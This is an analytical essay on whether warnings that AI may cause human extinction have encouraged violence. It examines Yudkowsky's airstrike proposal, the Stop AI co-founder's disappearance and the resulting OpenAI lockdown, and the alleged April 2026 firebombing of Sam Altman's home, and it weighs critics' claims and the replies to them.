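Yudkowsky concludes that the only force that could help is state force applied universally and predictably. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he says, the United States and China should state plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would support the strike despite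 that risk. He wants Altman to live under the same laws as everyone else and to fear no "fire in the night".

### Testing the distinction

Most people already think about force this way. They pay for the police and vote for politicians who promise long prison sentences, but they don't regard themselves as advocates of violence, and only a consistent pacifist would call them that.

However, predictability cannot be the whole difference. Suppose an animal-rights group tells a laboratory that it will burn the building down unless the experiments stop by June, and always keeps its word. The laboratory can foresee this force and avoid it by complying, yet it is the sort of violence that Yudkowsky condemns. His point about the short list of sources must explain the rest, because if every group with a cause could issue ultimatums, nobody could obey them all. People can also usually challenge laws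 through courts and elections.

By that standard the airstrike is the least lawful part of the proposal. A country that never signed the treaty had no vote on it, and the technicians inside the building may have had no say either. The Osirak raid is also an awkward precedent, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Yudkowsky could reply that states have always claimed a right to defend themselves against a mortal threat, and that a government's public ultimatum is very different from a private individual's bomb. That seems right to most people, but it justifies the strike more as self-defence than as law enforcement.

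The proposal also accepts some risk of nuclear war, and whether that is reasonable depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to cause extinction. Suppose that enforcing the ban would raise the chance of a nuclear war by 10 percentage points, and that such a war would kill half of humanity. The expected loss would be 5 per cent of everyone alive, so the ban would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 5 points to save lives overall. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would accept the ban even if it had only a one-in-ten chance of working, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent would refuse, because even a perfect ban could remove only that one point. These invented figures leave out future generations, who count in favour of the ban, and the benefits of advanced AI, which count against it.

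Yudkowsky would therefore have to show that extinction is likely and that a ban could hold without a war. The second looks hard to show. If China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, hardly anyone would expect Washington to obey. It might if American leaders had come to share his fear of extinction, as he hopes they will. Vice would have to defend its claim that any such strike between the two powers would start a war, "full stop". Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not start a war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the raid is a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond.

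The more important worry for the charge of incitement is that a reader will accept the stakes but ignore the condition that force be lawful. Such a reader could also plead self-defence, and may think one firebomb is minor compared with a nuclear exchange. Yudkowsky replies that the firebomb would achieve nothing, but this is a factual claim, and a frightened reader may disagree with it. He grants that stopping some research would gain a little time, and his colleague Scher thinks time is worth having. Commenters on the 2026 post suggested that an attacker might hope to scare other executives or prove that he was sincere.

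Yudkowsky relies on the argument that attacks would be futile, because he thinks it answers people who aren't convinced by moral arguments. When critics asked whether he was saying that terrorism would be worth it if it worked, he denied it and linked to his old essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He should have included that denial in the post itself, since it doesn't depend on whether an attack would succeed.

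The evidence that violence backfires is also weaker than he suggests. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Reading about peaceful protests made people more favourable to the cause, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent ones had no clear effect. On those results, a movement that turns violent misses out on added support but doesn't necessarily lose the support it has. The public would presumably judge an attempt to burn down a man's home more harshly than a violent protest.

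Yudkowsky also told readers in 2023 that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and that he expected everyone to die. This was a weakness because anyone who believes that only law can help, and that the law will never be passed, is already close to the "last resort" thinking that Amman and Meloy describe. By 2026 he had a more hopeful example to offer. He had told politicians who proposed a national ban on new data centres that an AI built abroad could kill Americans just as easily, and they later added limits on chip exports.

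Critics would have to show that real readers disregard the legal condition, and that they do so because of the passage about airstrikes rather than the forecast of extinction, which critics later held against Yudkowsky's book. An attacker's own account could provide that evidence, as Byron Williams's did in the case of Glenn Beck. Whether Yudkowsky would then be responsible for what the reader inferred is a separate question.

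Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that many people share his fears and obey the law, but the charge concerns the rare person who breaks it. They would need some reason to think that condemning violence reaches that person. The TIME essay did not condemn violence. Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force a day later on Twitter, where many of the magazine's readers would not have seen it.

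## The Stop AI co-founder and the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025

Unlike the TIME essay, Stop AI openly renounced violence, calling itself a nonviolent civil resistance group. Its members expected to block doors, go to jail and explain themselves to juries. But in November 2025 its co-founder Sam Kirchner reportedly told a colleague that he was finished with nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared he would attack its staff.

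### From blockades to a lockdown

Kirchner, a former electrical technician, moved from Seattle to the Bay Area to campaign against AI and spent four months in a homeless shelter there. Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics, left two teenage children in Miami. He had already protested over climate change and abortion rights. In UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he traces his fear of AI to his college years and says that the launch of ChatGPT made it more concrete. Their group had about four full-time members and 15 volunteers.

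In September and October 2024, Stop AI members blocked the road outside OpenAI and then its entrance. On 22 February 2025, members chained the front doors shut and sat down in front of them. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial so a jury would hear about the risk of extinction. On 3 November, a member of their defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman with a subpoena.

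By then the group was arguing about its message. In late October members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful tone than Kirchner did. Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, say that Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting on 16 November after a dispute over the wording for a demonstration. Hall says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. The next day Kirchner apologised but complained that the movement was too slow. Hall remembers him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the police, but the call had no result.

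For the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately. It expelled Kirchner, who agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. Before dawn on Friday he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing, and the judge issued a bench warrant for his arrest. Colleagues found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there. They alerted the police again and warned the big AI companies.

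Shortly before 11 that morning, someone called 911 about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* describes a police radio recording in which officers named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. The company told employees to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with its logo when they left. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

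Nobody has publicly established how serious the threat was. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", but Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon until he vanished. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, acknowledged that the man near the office may not have been Kirchner. It also reported that he had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, but Stop AI had said only that he demanded money and that Hall came to fear he might get a weapon. Kirchner's own colleagues made some of the 911 calls, so OpenAI may have locked its doors because of their warning rather than a sighting of him outside.

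Goldman reported that Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. When Kaufmyn's trial opened that year, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since the lockdown, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). No attack by him is known to have followed. In June a jury convicted Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). She went to jail for two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* calls her probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI, though Reichstadter had spent time in the same jail in December for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI.

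### Slogans, accusations and a post about bullets

Weiss-Blatt's December 2025 Techdirt article, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, collected many of the group's statements. The slogan "AI Will Kill Us All" is a forecast, to which "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" adds a demand. Stop AI (2025) used a version of the second slogan to announce a protest that July, promising to protest peacefully and calling for a permanent government ban. An earlier proposal, since deleted, would have banned neural networks above a limit on computing power and sent violators to prison for life. Dozens of existing models had already passed that limit in training. The penalty is extreme, but only a state could impose it, so the proposal calls for state force.

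The accusations of murder are worse. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said he wanted an aggressive prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Asking for a prosecution is lawful, but the group also justified its blockades by accusing OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone". Reichstadter wrote of the company, "These people want to see you dead", which is almost certainly false, since OpenAI's employees would die along with everyone else. The group's account even called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", though he runs the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum whose users have warned about AI for years.

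This sort of language continued after Kirchner's time in the group. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He urged people to respond nonviolently, but anyone who took the image literally could claim that violence was self-defence.

Reichstadter had gone further in September 2024, the month of the first blockades. He wrote that if AGI developers "were treated with reasonable precaution proportional to the danger", many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans in all areas.) The sentence is conditional, names nobody and doesn't ask anyone to shoot, and Reichstadter could say that he only meant to convey how great the danger was. But it presents killing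 developers as a proportionate precaution. It also has none of the limits Yudkowsky placed on his airstrike, which a government would carry out under a treaty and after a warning. Reichstadter's sentence falls just short of calling for private violence, and a reader who agreed with it would need little more persuasion to commit it.

This post is far better evidence against Stop AI than the group's forecast, which other groups share without talking this way. PauseAI US also thinks that AI companies are endangering the world, but it requires volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law. It also vets the signs at its protests and sometimes rejects ones that show blood or anything else that could suggest violence. Stop AI claimed to forbid even jokes about violence. Reichstadter broke that rule, and ten months later the group's press release still listed him first among its contacts. The group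 says it removed him in 2025, but he spoke at its press conference in 2026, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated. Stop AI deserves credit for expelling Kirchner, but it seems to have been much more lenient with Reichstadter, who had written about shooting people.

The necessity defence that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use raises a subtler problem. It excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, and Reichstadter appealed to the same idea as he chained OpenAI's doors, claiming a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". Many peaceful protesters have made this argument, and putting a padlock on a closed office is a minor act to justify. But the principle seems to justify more serious acts as the harm to be prevented grows, and here the feared harm is everyone's death. A defendant also normally has to show that there was no adequate legal alternative, which is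 close to the "last resort" thinking that Amman and Meloy treat as a warning sign. Reichstadter limited his claim to nonviolent action, but someone who accepted the rest of his argument and had lost faith in nonviolence would no longer have that limit.

### Weiss-Blatt's argument

Weiss-Blatt thinks Kirchner's case shows how talk of imminent doom can turn an abstract fear into a threat to real people. In her view, believing that everyone is about to die puts a person under a strain that makes it hard to cope with anything else. Ordinary deterrents stop working, and almost any act can seem justified if it would save the world. She quotes Kirchner saying that a criminal record "doesn't matter" if "we're going to be dead here pretty soon". She also blames the wider movement, citing an essay that accuses its more extreme figures, such as Yudkowsky, of setting the stakes and using urgency to influence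 people.

Kirchner's friends support part of this. They describe him as hotheaded, dogmatic and distressed by his belief that superhuman AI was close and would almost certainly kill everyone. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. One fellow activist had urged him to tone it down and take a breath. In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, whose mail bombs killed three people. She was right to worry, but many angry protest groups never turn to bombing, and as far as anyone knows, no one in Stop AI has.

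But her account of how he became dangerous doesn't quite fit the events. She quotes with approval City Journal's description of a disaffected young man in a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". Stop AI was doing the opposite that autumn, having elected a leader who wanted less gloom, and Hall thinks the change left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared". The immediate quarrels were over wording and money. His fear of extinction may have made them feel unbearable, but so may facing a criminal trial while losing control of a group he had founded.

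Kirchner is also a poor example of stochastic terrorism, because he was one of the speakers, not an unknown listener, and everyone in the group knew him. His case looks more like what can happen in a small, intense organisation whose members persuade one another.

To explain their beliefs, the group's members often cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 20 per cent. Kaufmyn quoted Altman's remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". An expert quoted by Futurism said that talk of such stakes "is everywhere in Silicon Valley". If hearing such talk endangered Kirchner, the blame extends well beyond Yudkowsky, to Altman, whose company Kirchner allegedly threatened.

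Counting cases reveals little about whether belief in AI doom makes people dangerous. One alleged threat among the millions of people who have heard that AI might kill everyone suggests a tiny risk per listener, but it is a high rate among the 20 or so people active in Stop AI. That rate doesn't show that the beliefs made them dangerous, because a group that sets out to break the law attracts unusually determined people. Kaufmyn, whose own response was to sit down in front of a door, told reporters that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years and asked them to imagine what they would do if they believed that.

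### A group that reported its founder

The same events can make Stop AI look like a safeguard. Its members refused Kirchner money, expelled him, called the police at least twice, warned the companies and published his name. They shared his fears but reported him because they took nonviolence seriously. A man with the same beliefs and no organisation around him might have alarmed nobody until he attacked. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's later leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do", though it seems to have stopped working for Kirchner after about a year of blockades.

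Stop AI also handled parts of the crisis badly. Its public statement ended with a message to Kirchner: "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might come for them, and said that his time working on AI in any capacity had to be over. Kaufmyn evidently disagreed, since at the press conference before her trial she appealed to him over a livestream to get in touch so that they could "go forward in unity and fight this together". Letting a man in crisis know that people still cared about him was kind and probably sensible, but offering him a place in the fight again was a mistake.

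Both accounts could be true, since a group can reinforce a man's fears for a year and then do the right thing when he frightens them. But they conflict over whether Kirchner would have been more or less dangerous without Stop AI. It would help to know what he was like before he joined the cause, and whether he justified violence in the group's language of murder and self-defence or was mainly furious at Hall. Byron Williams named his source after his arrest, but nobody has published a comparable account from Kirchner.

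Police records should also show who made the 911 calls, whether any caller had heard the threat from Kirchner himself, and whether he ever tried to buy a gun. Buying one would have been preparation for an attack, whereas a threat made in a rage might not have led to violence. The records might also show what members told the police on the Monday. If they passed on his remark about nonviolence, the police had four days' warning and apparently did little with it. If they were vague, the group withheld information that week that OpenAI's staff had good reason to want.

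## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Nobody has published Kirchner's own account of what he intended. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters five months later, left far more material, including chat messages, essays, a recorded interview, and a document that police say they found on him. He has pleaded not guilty, and as of July 2026 no court had decided whether he was guilty.

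### The allegations and the charges

The most detailed official account is *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement that only had to show enough evidence to justify an arrest. It alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported him saying that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and say he had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

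The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name and listed names and addresses of apparent chief executives, board members and investors. The writer said that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, which suggests that he wrote it before he knew how the attack would end. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discussed the danger from AI. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to take his survival as "a sign from the divine" and redeem himself. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

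Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the second charge doesn't require a gun. He may also have had a gun. Two days after the attack, a hotel housekeeper found one in a room registered to him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

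The state of California charged the defendant with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He denied all eight state charges on 5 May.

At a bail hearing a week later, the prosecutor claimed the suspect had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun, drive to California and find Altman, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. She said he wanted to kill the people in the house or "flush them out" and kill them as they left. His public defender, Diamond Ward, described him as a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, whose mental health had declined. She asked for his release, or bail of $10,000. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that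 he might be seriously mentally ill, but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at a house, "no matter how incompetently", and kept him in jail to protect the public.

Police have also looked into whether he had help. A young woman phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the hotel the next day. Maxwell reports that the authorities had not explained the trip. An accomplice would make this a less convincing case of stochastic terrorism, which is supposed to involve isolated strangers. But a request for a late checkout is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have known nothing about his plans.

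In July the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Prosecutors at the hearing must show there is enough evidence for a trial, so a ruling in their favour would not mean the defendant was guilty.

### What he had watched and written

Andy Mills, host of the AI podcast The Last Invention, interviewed Moreno-Gama, then 19, in late January 2026, about ten weeks before the attack. Mills's colleagues had noticed his posts in Stop AI's online forum. Longview Investigations, which produces the podcast, published an edited version of the interview in April. In it, Moreno-Gama described how he came to fear AI. He said he had argued about politics in YouTube comments since he was a boy, first as a fan of the conservative Ben Shapiro and later of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Through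 YouTube, he then discovered Yudkowsky and two other prominent people who warn about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the entrepreneur Connor Leahy. He found their arguments sensible, and it began to "really worry" him that their opponents rarely had good replies.

He started by posting comments, then tried to convince his parents and other people he knew. In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), he recalls that his mother suggested he join an organisation and that he chose PauseAI in 2024. "Join" probably overstates his involvement, since PauseAI says that he posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years and never attended an event, took part in a campaign or held a role.

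After he posted on 3 December 2025 about being "close to midnight", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that it banned him only after the attack. A moderator then started deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them.

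He was more direct at Stop AI, where he introduced himself on the group's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it gave him a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack. When one of Mills's colleagues asked him privately what he had meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering Brian Thompson, the head of a health insurance company.

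In the interview he played this down as a provocation that nobody should take literally. He said he wanted policy, such as a limit on the size of data centres, and that people should exhaust peaceful means "before we even think about violence". Mills asked whether people should prevent extinction by whatever means necessary. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama said "no comment". He didn't think anyone should kill Altman, but the reason he gave was practical: "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent".

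He also published six long posts on Substack, a newsletter site, between January and March. In "A Eulogy for Man" he wrote that "a few insecure men at the top" had decided to build a superior intelligence, and asked whether everyone else should just let it happen. He praised two figures, the Martyr and the Warrior. The Warrior would give his life for his ideas and was also "willing to kill". He told readers he hoped to see them again "in a different life", which sounds like a farewell now, though readers at the time might have taken it for melodrama. His Substack also promoted "IQ nationalism", according to the description of a podcast episode called *The First Anti-AI Firebombing*.

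Several people saw warning signs before the attack. PauseAI's moderators had seen one ambiguous post, and Stop AI had seen one alarming question. Mills and his colleagues had the most evidence: the question, the message about "Luigi-ing" and the refusal to rule out violence. But Mills thought him "earnest" and "cogent", and many young men say worse things online and never hurt anyone.

### The defence's account

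Ward has said since April that Moreno-Gama is autistic and was having a mental health crisis. She told reporters that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). By July she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality that can include delusions or hallucinations, at the time of the attack. She says he sought treatment, began seeing a psychiatrist in February and received more than one diagnosis.

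The court has heard that one of the diagnoses qualifies him for mental health diversion, in which a California judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment and can later dismiss the charges. In July the defence said it was not pursuing diversion for now.

Ward's claim needs the same caution as the prosecution's. She has an obvious interest in making it, and the prosecutor complained in May that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that she didn't have to hand over more until a month before trial. The diagnosis may well be right, but it doesn't by itself show what Moreno-Gama was thinking on 10 April. The alleged weeks of planning don't refute her, since a deluded person can rent a car and keep to a schedule. Mills's impression doesn't count for much either, since he isn't a clinician and spoke to Moreno-Gama before the visits to the psychiatrist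 began.

### Reasons and causes

The evidence that Moreno-Gama believed AI might wipe out humanity is very strong. It is better in one respect than the evidence linking Byron Williams to Glenn Beck, because Williams named Beck after his arrest, when he stood to gain by sharing the blame. Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky in January, before anyone had accused him of a crime. If he wrote the document, he also gave extinction as a reason for the attack, and it would be hard to argue that he targeted Altman only because Altman was rich, or that AI had nothing to do with it.

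Altman at first linked the attack to the New Yorker's critical article about him, though he later took back the word "incendiary". The article probably didn't give Moreno-Gama the idea, because it appeared only days before the attack and prosecutors say the planning took weeks.

The record cannot show that he would have been peaceful without the belief. He said he had worried about AI since at least 2024, and nobody has accused him of any violence before April 2026, so something else must have changed. Perhaps he came to think that time was running out, as the "midnight" post suggests, but his mental health was also getting worse over the same months.

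The illness and the belief could be related in at least three ways. The first is that he might have become violent anyway and picked another target. He already took an interest in the Mangione case, and told Mills it was "interesting" that so many people could excuse the killing, though he said he disagreed with it. If he had never heard of superintelligence, he might have attacked an insurance executive. In that case, AI warnings affected his choice of target but not whether he attacked anyone. The Hate Map may have had the same effect on Floyd Corkins.

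The belief might instead have been enough on its own, with the illness making little difference. People who blame the warnings need to show this above all, but the defence's account, if true, makes it less likely.

The third possibility is that the warnings and the illness were both necessary for the attack. Millions of people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and most people with psychosis never attack anybody, but the combination could have been dangerous in this man. If so, blaming one would not rule out blaming the other, though people tend to argue as if it did.

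Choosing between these would take evidence that isn't public: when the psychosis began, whether his delusions were about AI, and what he wrote to people between February and April. A trial may not provide it, because prosecutors have to prove that he meant to kill, but not how he came to fear AI or what he would have done otherwise.

Yudkowsky has argued that attacks are pointless because one person cannot stop AI. Moreno-Gama said almost exactly this in the January interview. If the prosecutors' account is right, this belief did not hold him back for long. The document's author wanted to "lead by example" so that others would attack too, which suggests he had accepted that one attacker would achieve little and concluded that there should be more. He may only have told the interviewer what seemed safe to say. But he objected to killing Altman on the grounds that it wouldn't work, and a person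 whose only objection is practical can change his mind when he thinks of a new plan. He had also described violence as a last resort after peaceful means, without ruling it out.

### Two other incidents in April

Commentators often group the firebombing with two other incidents from the same month. The San Francisco Standard reported one of them, also at Altman's home, on 12 April. Moreno-Gama was already in custody, so he can't have carried it out. The motive is unclear, and people may target a famous billionaire's home for reasons unrelated to fears of human extinction from AI.

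The other was in Indianapolis, where somebody fired shots at a councilman's door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Whoever left it presumably opposed data centres, or wanted to appear to, but the note didn't mention extinction or even AI. Americans fight data centres over electricity bills, water, noise and land, and a person can hate one planned nearby without having heard of Yudkowsky.

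Of the three incidents within a month, only the firebombing has a documented connection to the fear that AI will kill everyone.

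## Who blamed AI warnings for the Altman attack, and the replies

On the day of the attack, Altman blamed words, specifically a critical article that the New Yorker had just published. He wrote about it in a post with a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would deter the next attacker. Someone had told him that the article made things more dangerous for him at an anxious time, and he had brushed this aside. Awake in the middle of the night, he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later said that "incendiary" was a bad choice of word for the article, Lauren Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*. Kelly Sims, in a post that thezvi reproduces, complained that the magazine had strung together "quarter-truths" from Altman's bitter competitors, and that this had consequences.

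thezvi found the article fair and accurate. His own guess is that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic announced that week, set off someone who was already close to violence. Like the article, the model came too late to have started the weeks of planning that prosecutors allege, though either might have affected the date.

By Sunday, two days after the attack, Krishnan was blaming people who warn about extinction. Federal prosecutors had not yet filed charges.

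### The "logical outcome" of a belief

In his post, Krishnan told "the doomers" not to rely on saying that they condemned the attack and had always called violence irrational. He thought this standard defence was inadequate because he saw the attack as the "logical outcome" of the thesis in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The phrase could mean that anyone who accepts the thesis and reasons correctly will come to support violence. João Camargo, another poster thezvi quotes, argued this. He wrote that if Altman and other AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified", and that people who believe the forecast but reject the killing are incoherent.

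This argument relies on premises that are not in the book. Suppose that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and that Altman is trying to build one. That would justify firebombing him only if the attack would prevent the disaster and killing a man for that purpose is permissible. Soares and Yudkowsky deny that an attack would prevent the disaster. thezvi also denies that killing him would be permissible, since violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

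Dossier offers a better version of the argument. It says that many people in the movement are utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences and so think a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. Extinction is the largest harm there is, so the ideology has "no logical ceiling on justified action". Replying that an attack would almost certainly fail doesn't refute this. With about eight billion people alive, a crude utilitarian would count eight lives saved for one taken if killing one man raised humanity's chance of survival by one in a billion. To reject the killing, that utilitarian would need to believe it makes survival less likely, for instance by discrediting the people campaigning for a treaty. This may well be true, but the experiments on violent protest support it only weakly. A rule against murder that doesn't depend on such calculations is a much safer answer.

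Dossier also complained that no prominent doomer had said what followers should do if democracy proves too slow. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who had argued years earlier that good ends don't justify such means among humans. But one of his own readers also raised the question. A commenter on his post *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asked, apparently in earnest, "And when the Law refuses to act? What then?" The commenter also asked whether any moral principle makes violence by private people always wrong.

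Krishnan may have meant, more loosely, that an attack was the predictable result of spreading the thesis to a large audience. His impatience with condemnations would then make more sense, because some reader may still draw an inference that an author has repeatedly rejected. John Alioto, an AI engineer, made a similar point after the attack in a debate that Liron Shapira published as *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto argued that people who can trace a long path from today's AI to the end of the world should easily see how talk of airstrikes might affect somebody.

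Krishnan has a point that the belief could plausibly lead someone to violence, but that isn't evidence that it did. There is some evidence in this case, because Moreno-Gama named Yudkowsky as an influence and the document that police say they found on him discussed extinction. This supports the claim that the belief gave him a reason, but not that it was enough to make a peaceful person violent, and Krishnan offered no other evidence.

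Anyone who worries about violence should also be wary of the strict version of the argument, because it implies that frightened people's own beliefs commit them to murder. Trey Goff, also quoted by thezvi, told those who condemned the attack to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. That is a terrible thing to say to the one listener in a million who might take political argument literally. thezvi describes a trap in which people who endorse violence are monsters and people who reject it can't really believe what they say, so nobody has to listen to either group. Krishnan didn't taunt anyone, but when a White House adviser calls an attack the logical outcome of a belief, he lends some authority to the inference he wants people not to draw.

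### Garry Tan's case against the movement

Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to lead, made the most sweeping accusation. Writing on Garry's List, he called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and blamed almost everyone who had helped spread it, saying they have to "own what it produces". He said donors had put more than $1 billion into warning about extinction, newspapers had run sympathetic profiles because stories about the apocalypse attract readers, and politicians had used the fear to gain influence.

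Tan gives more evidence from the case than most of the accusers do. Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, after a holy war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Four months before the attack, he recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to what Tan calls his PauseAI followers. In a January post, he called extinction "nearly certain" and wrote that "we must deal with the threat first and ask questions later". The post included a poem that imagined the children of AI developers dying. In a memoir for a college English class, he described himself as a consequentialist who gave little credit to good intentions if the results were bad.

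These details make it hard to argue that the ideas were incidental to him, but they also suggest that he brought something of his own to them. The book contains no fantasies about dead children, and many students call themselves consequentialists without having heard of superintelligence.

Other parts of Tan's case are weaker. He quotes Yudkowsky's statement that the "most likely result" of building a superhuman AI is that everyone dies, but glosses it as "Not probably. Not maybe." He notes that Soares tweeted about Altman "doing terrible stuff" on the night of the attack, but the plan was already weeks old, so the tweet can't have caused it. He counts the shooting in Indianapolis as a product of the same ideology, though the note at the scene mentioned only data centres. If organisations that depend on fear of extinction have an incentive to sustain it, as he says, AI companies also have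 an incentive to play it down, and neither incentive explains the attack on Altman.

Tan also says that Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" in PauseAI, while PauseAI says he had no role. They may be using the word differently. On Discord, a "role" is a tag attached to a user's name, and many servers let users pick their own. Six such tags would show interest but wouldn't make him an official. A more troubling allegation is that when a member of the server complained about violent rhetoric, moderators deleted the complaint and left the rhetoric up. If that happened, it was a failure, whether or not it had any bearing on this attack.

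Tan attributes the worst remarks he collects to a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and to a PauseAI leader. He says the spokesperson talked on camera about people walking to the labs to "burn them down", and that the PauseAI leader wrote of an Anthropic researcher that she "deserves whatever is coming to her". If he quotes them fairly, the first sounds like a call for private violence and the second comes close to approving of it. Neither remark is a forecast, and people can warn about extinction without saying such things. Tan doesn't show that Moreno-Gama came across either remark, so they are better evidence about the people who made them than about what caused the attack.

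Tan's sharpest criticism is of how Yudkowsky rejects violence. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he didn't attack data centres, he replied that nobody who saw the headline would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan concluded that Yudkowsky's restraint was "strategic, not moral". thezvi considers this perhaps the worst argument of all. He says people emphasise that violence wouldn't work because listeners might doubt this. Since nearly everyone already agrees that violence is wrong, he argues, people don't normally have to add that they would refuse to commit murder even if it worked.

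thezvi is right about what such an answer reveals of the speaker, but Tan is on to something about its effect on an audience. Moreno-Gama gave much the same practical reason in January for not killing Altman, and if the charges are true it failed to restrain him. Of all the accusations, this has some of the best support from the case itself. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to say both things every time. The Future of Life Institute, which Tan singles out for its wealth and which is PauseAI's largest funder, left no doubt about the moral point. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), issued the same day, its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

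PauseAI denies responsibility and also claims that it makes attacks less likely. It argues that if peaceful movements disappeared, frightened people would still act, but alone, "without community, without accountability", and with nobody to urge restraint or suggest lawful action. Moreno-Gama's mother seems to have had a similar idea when she suggested that he join an organisation.

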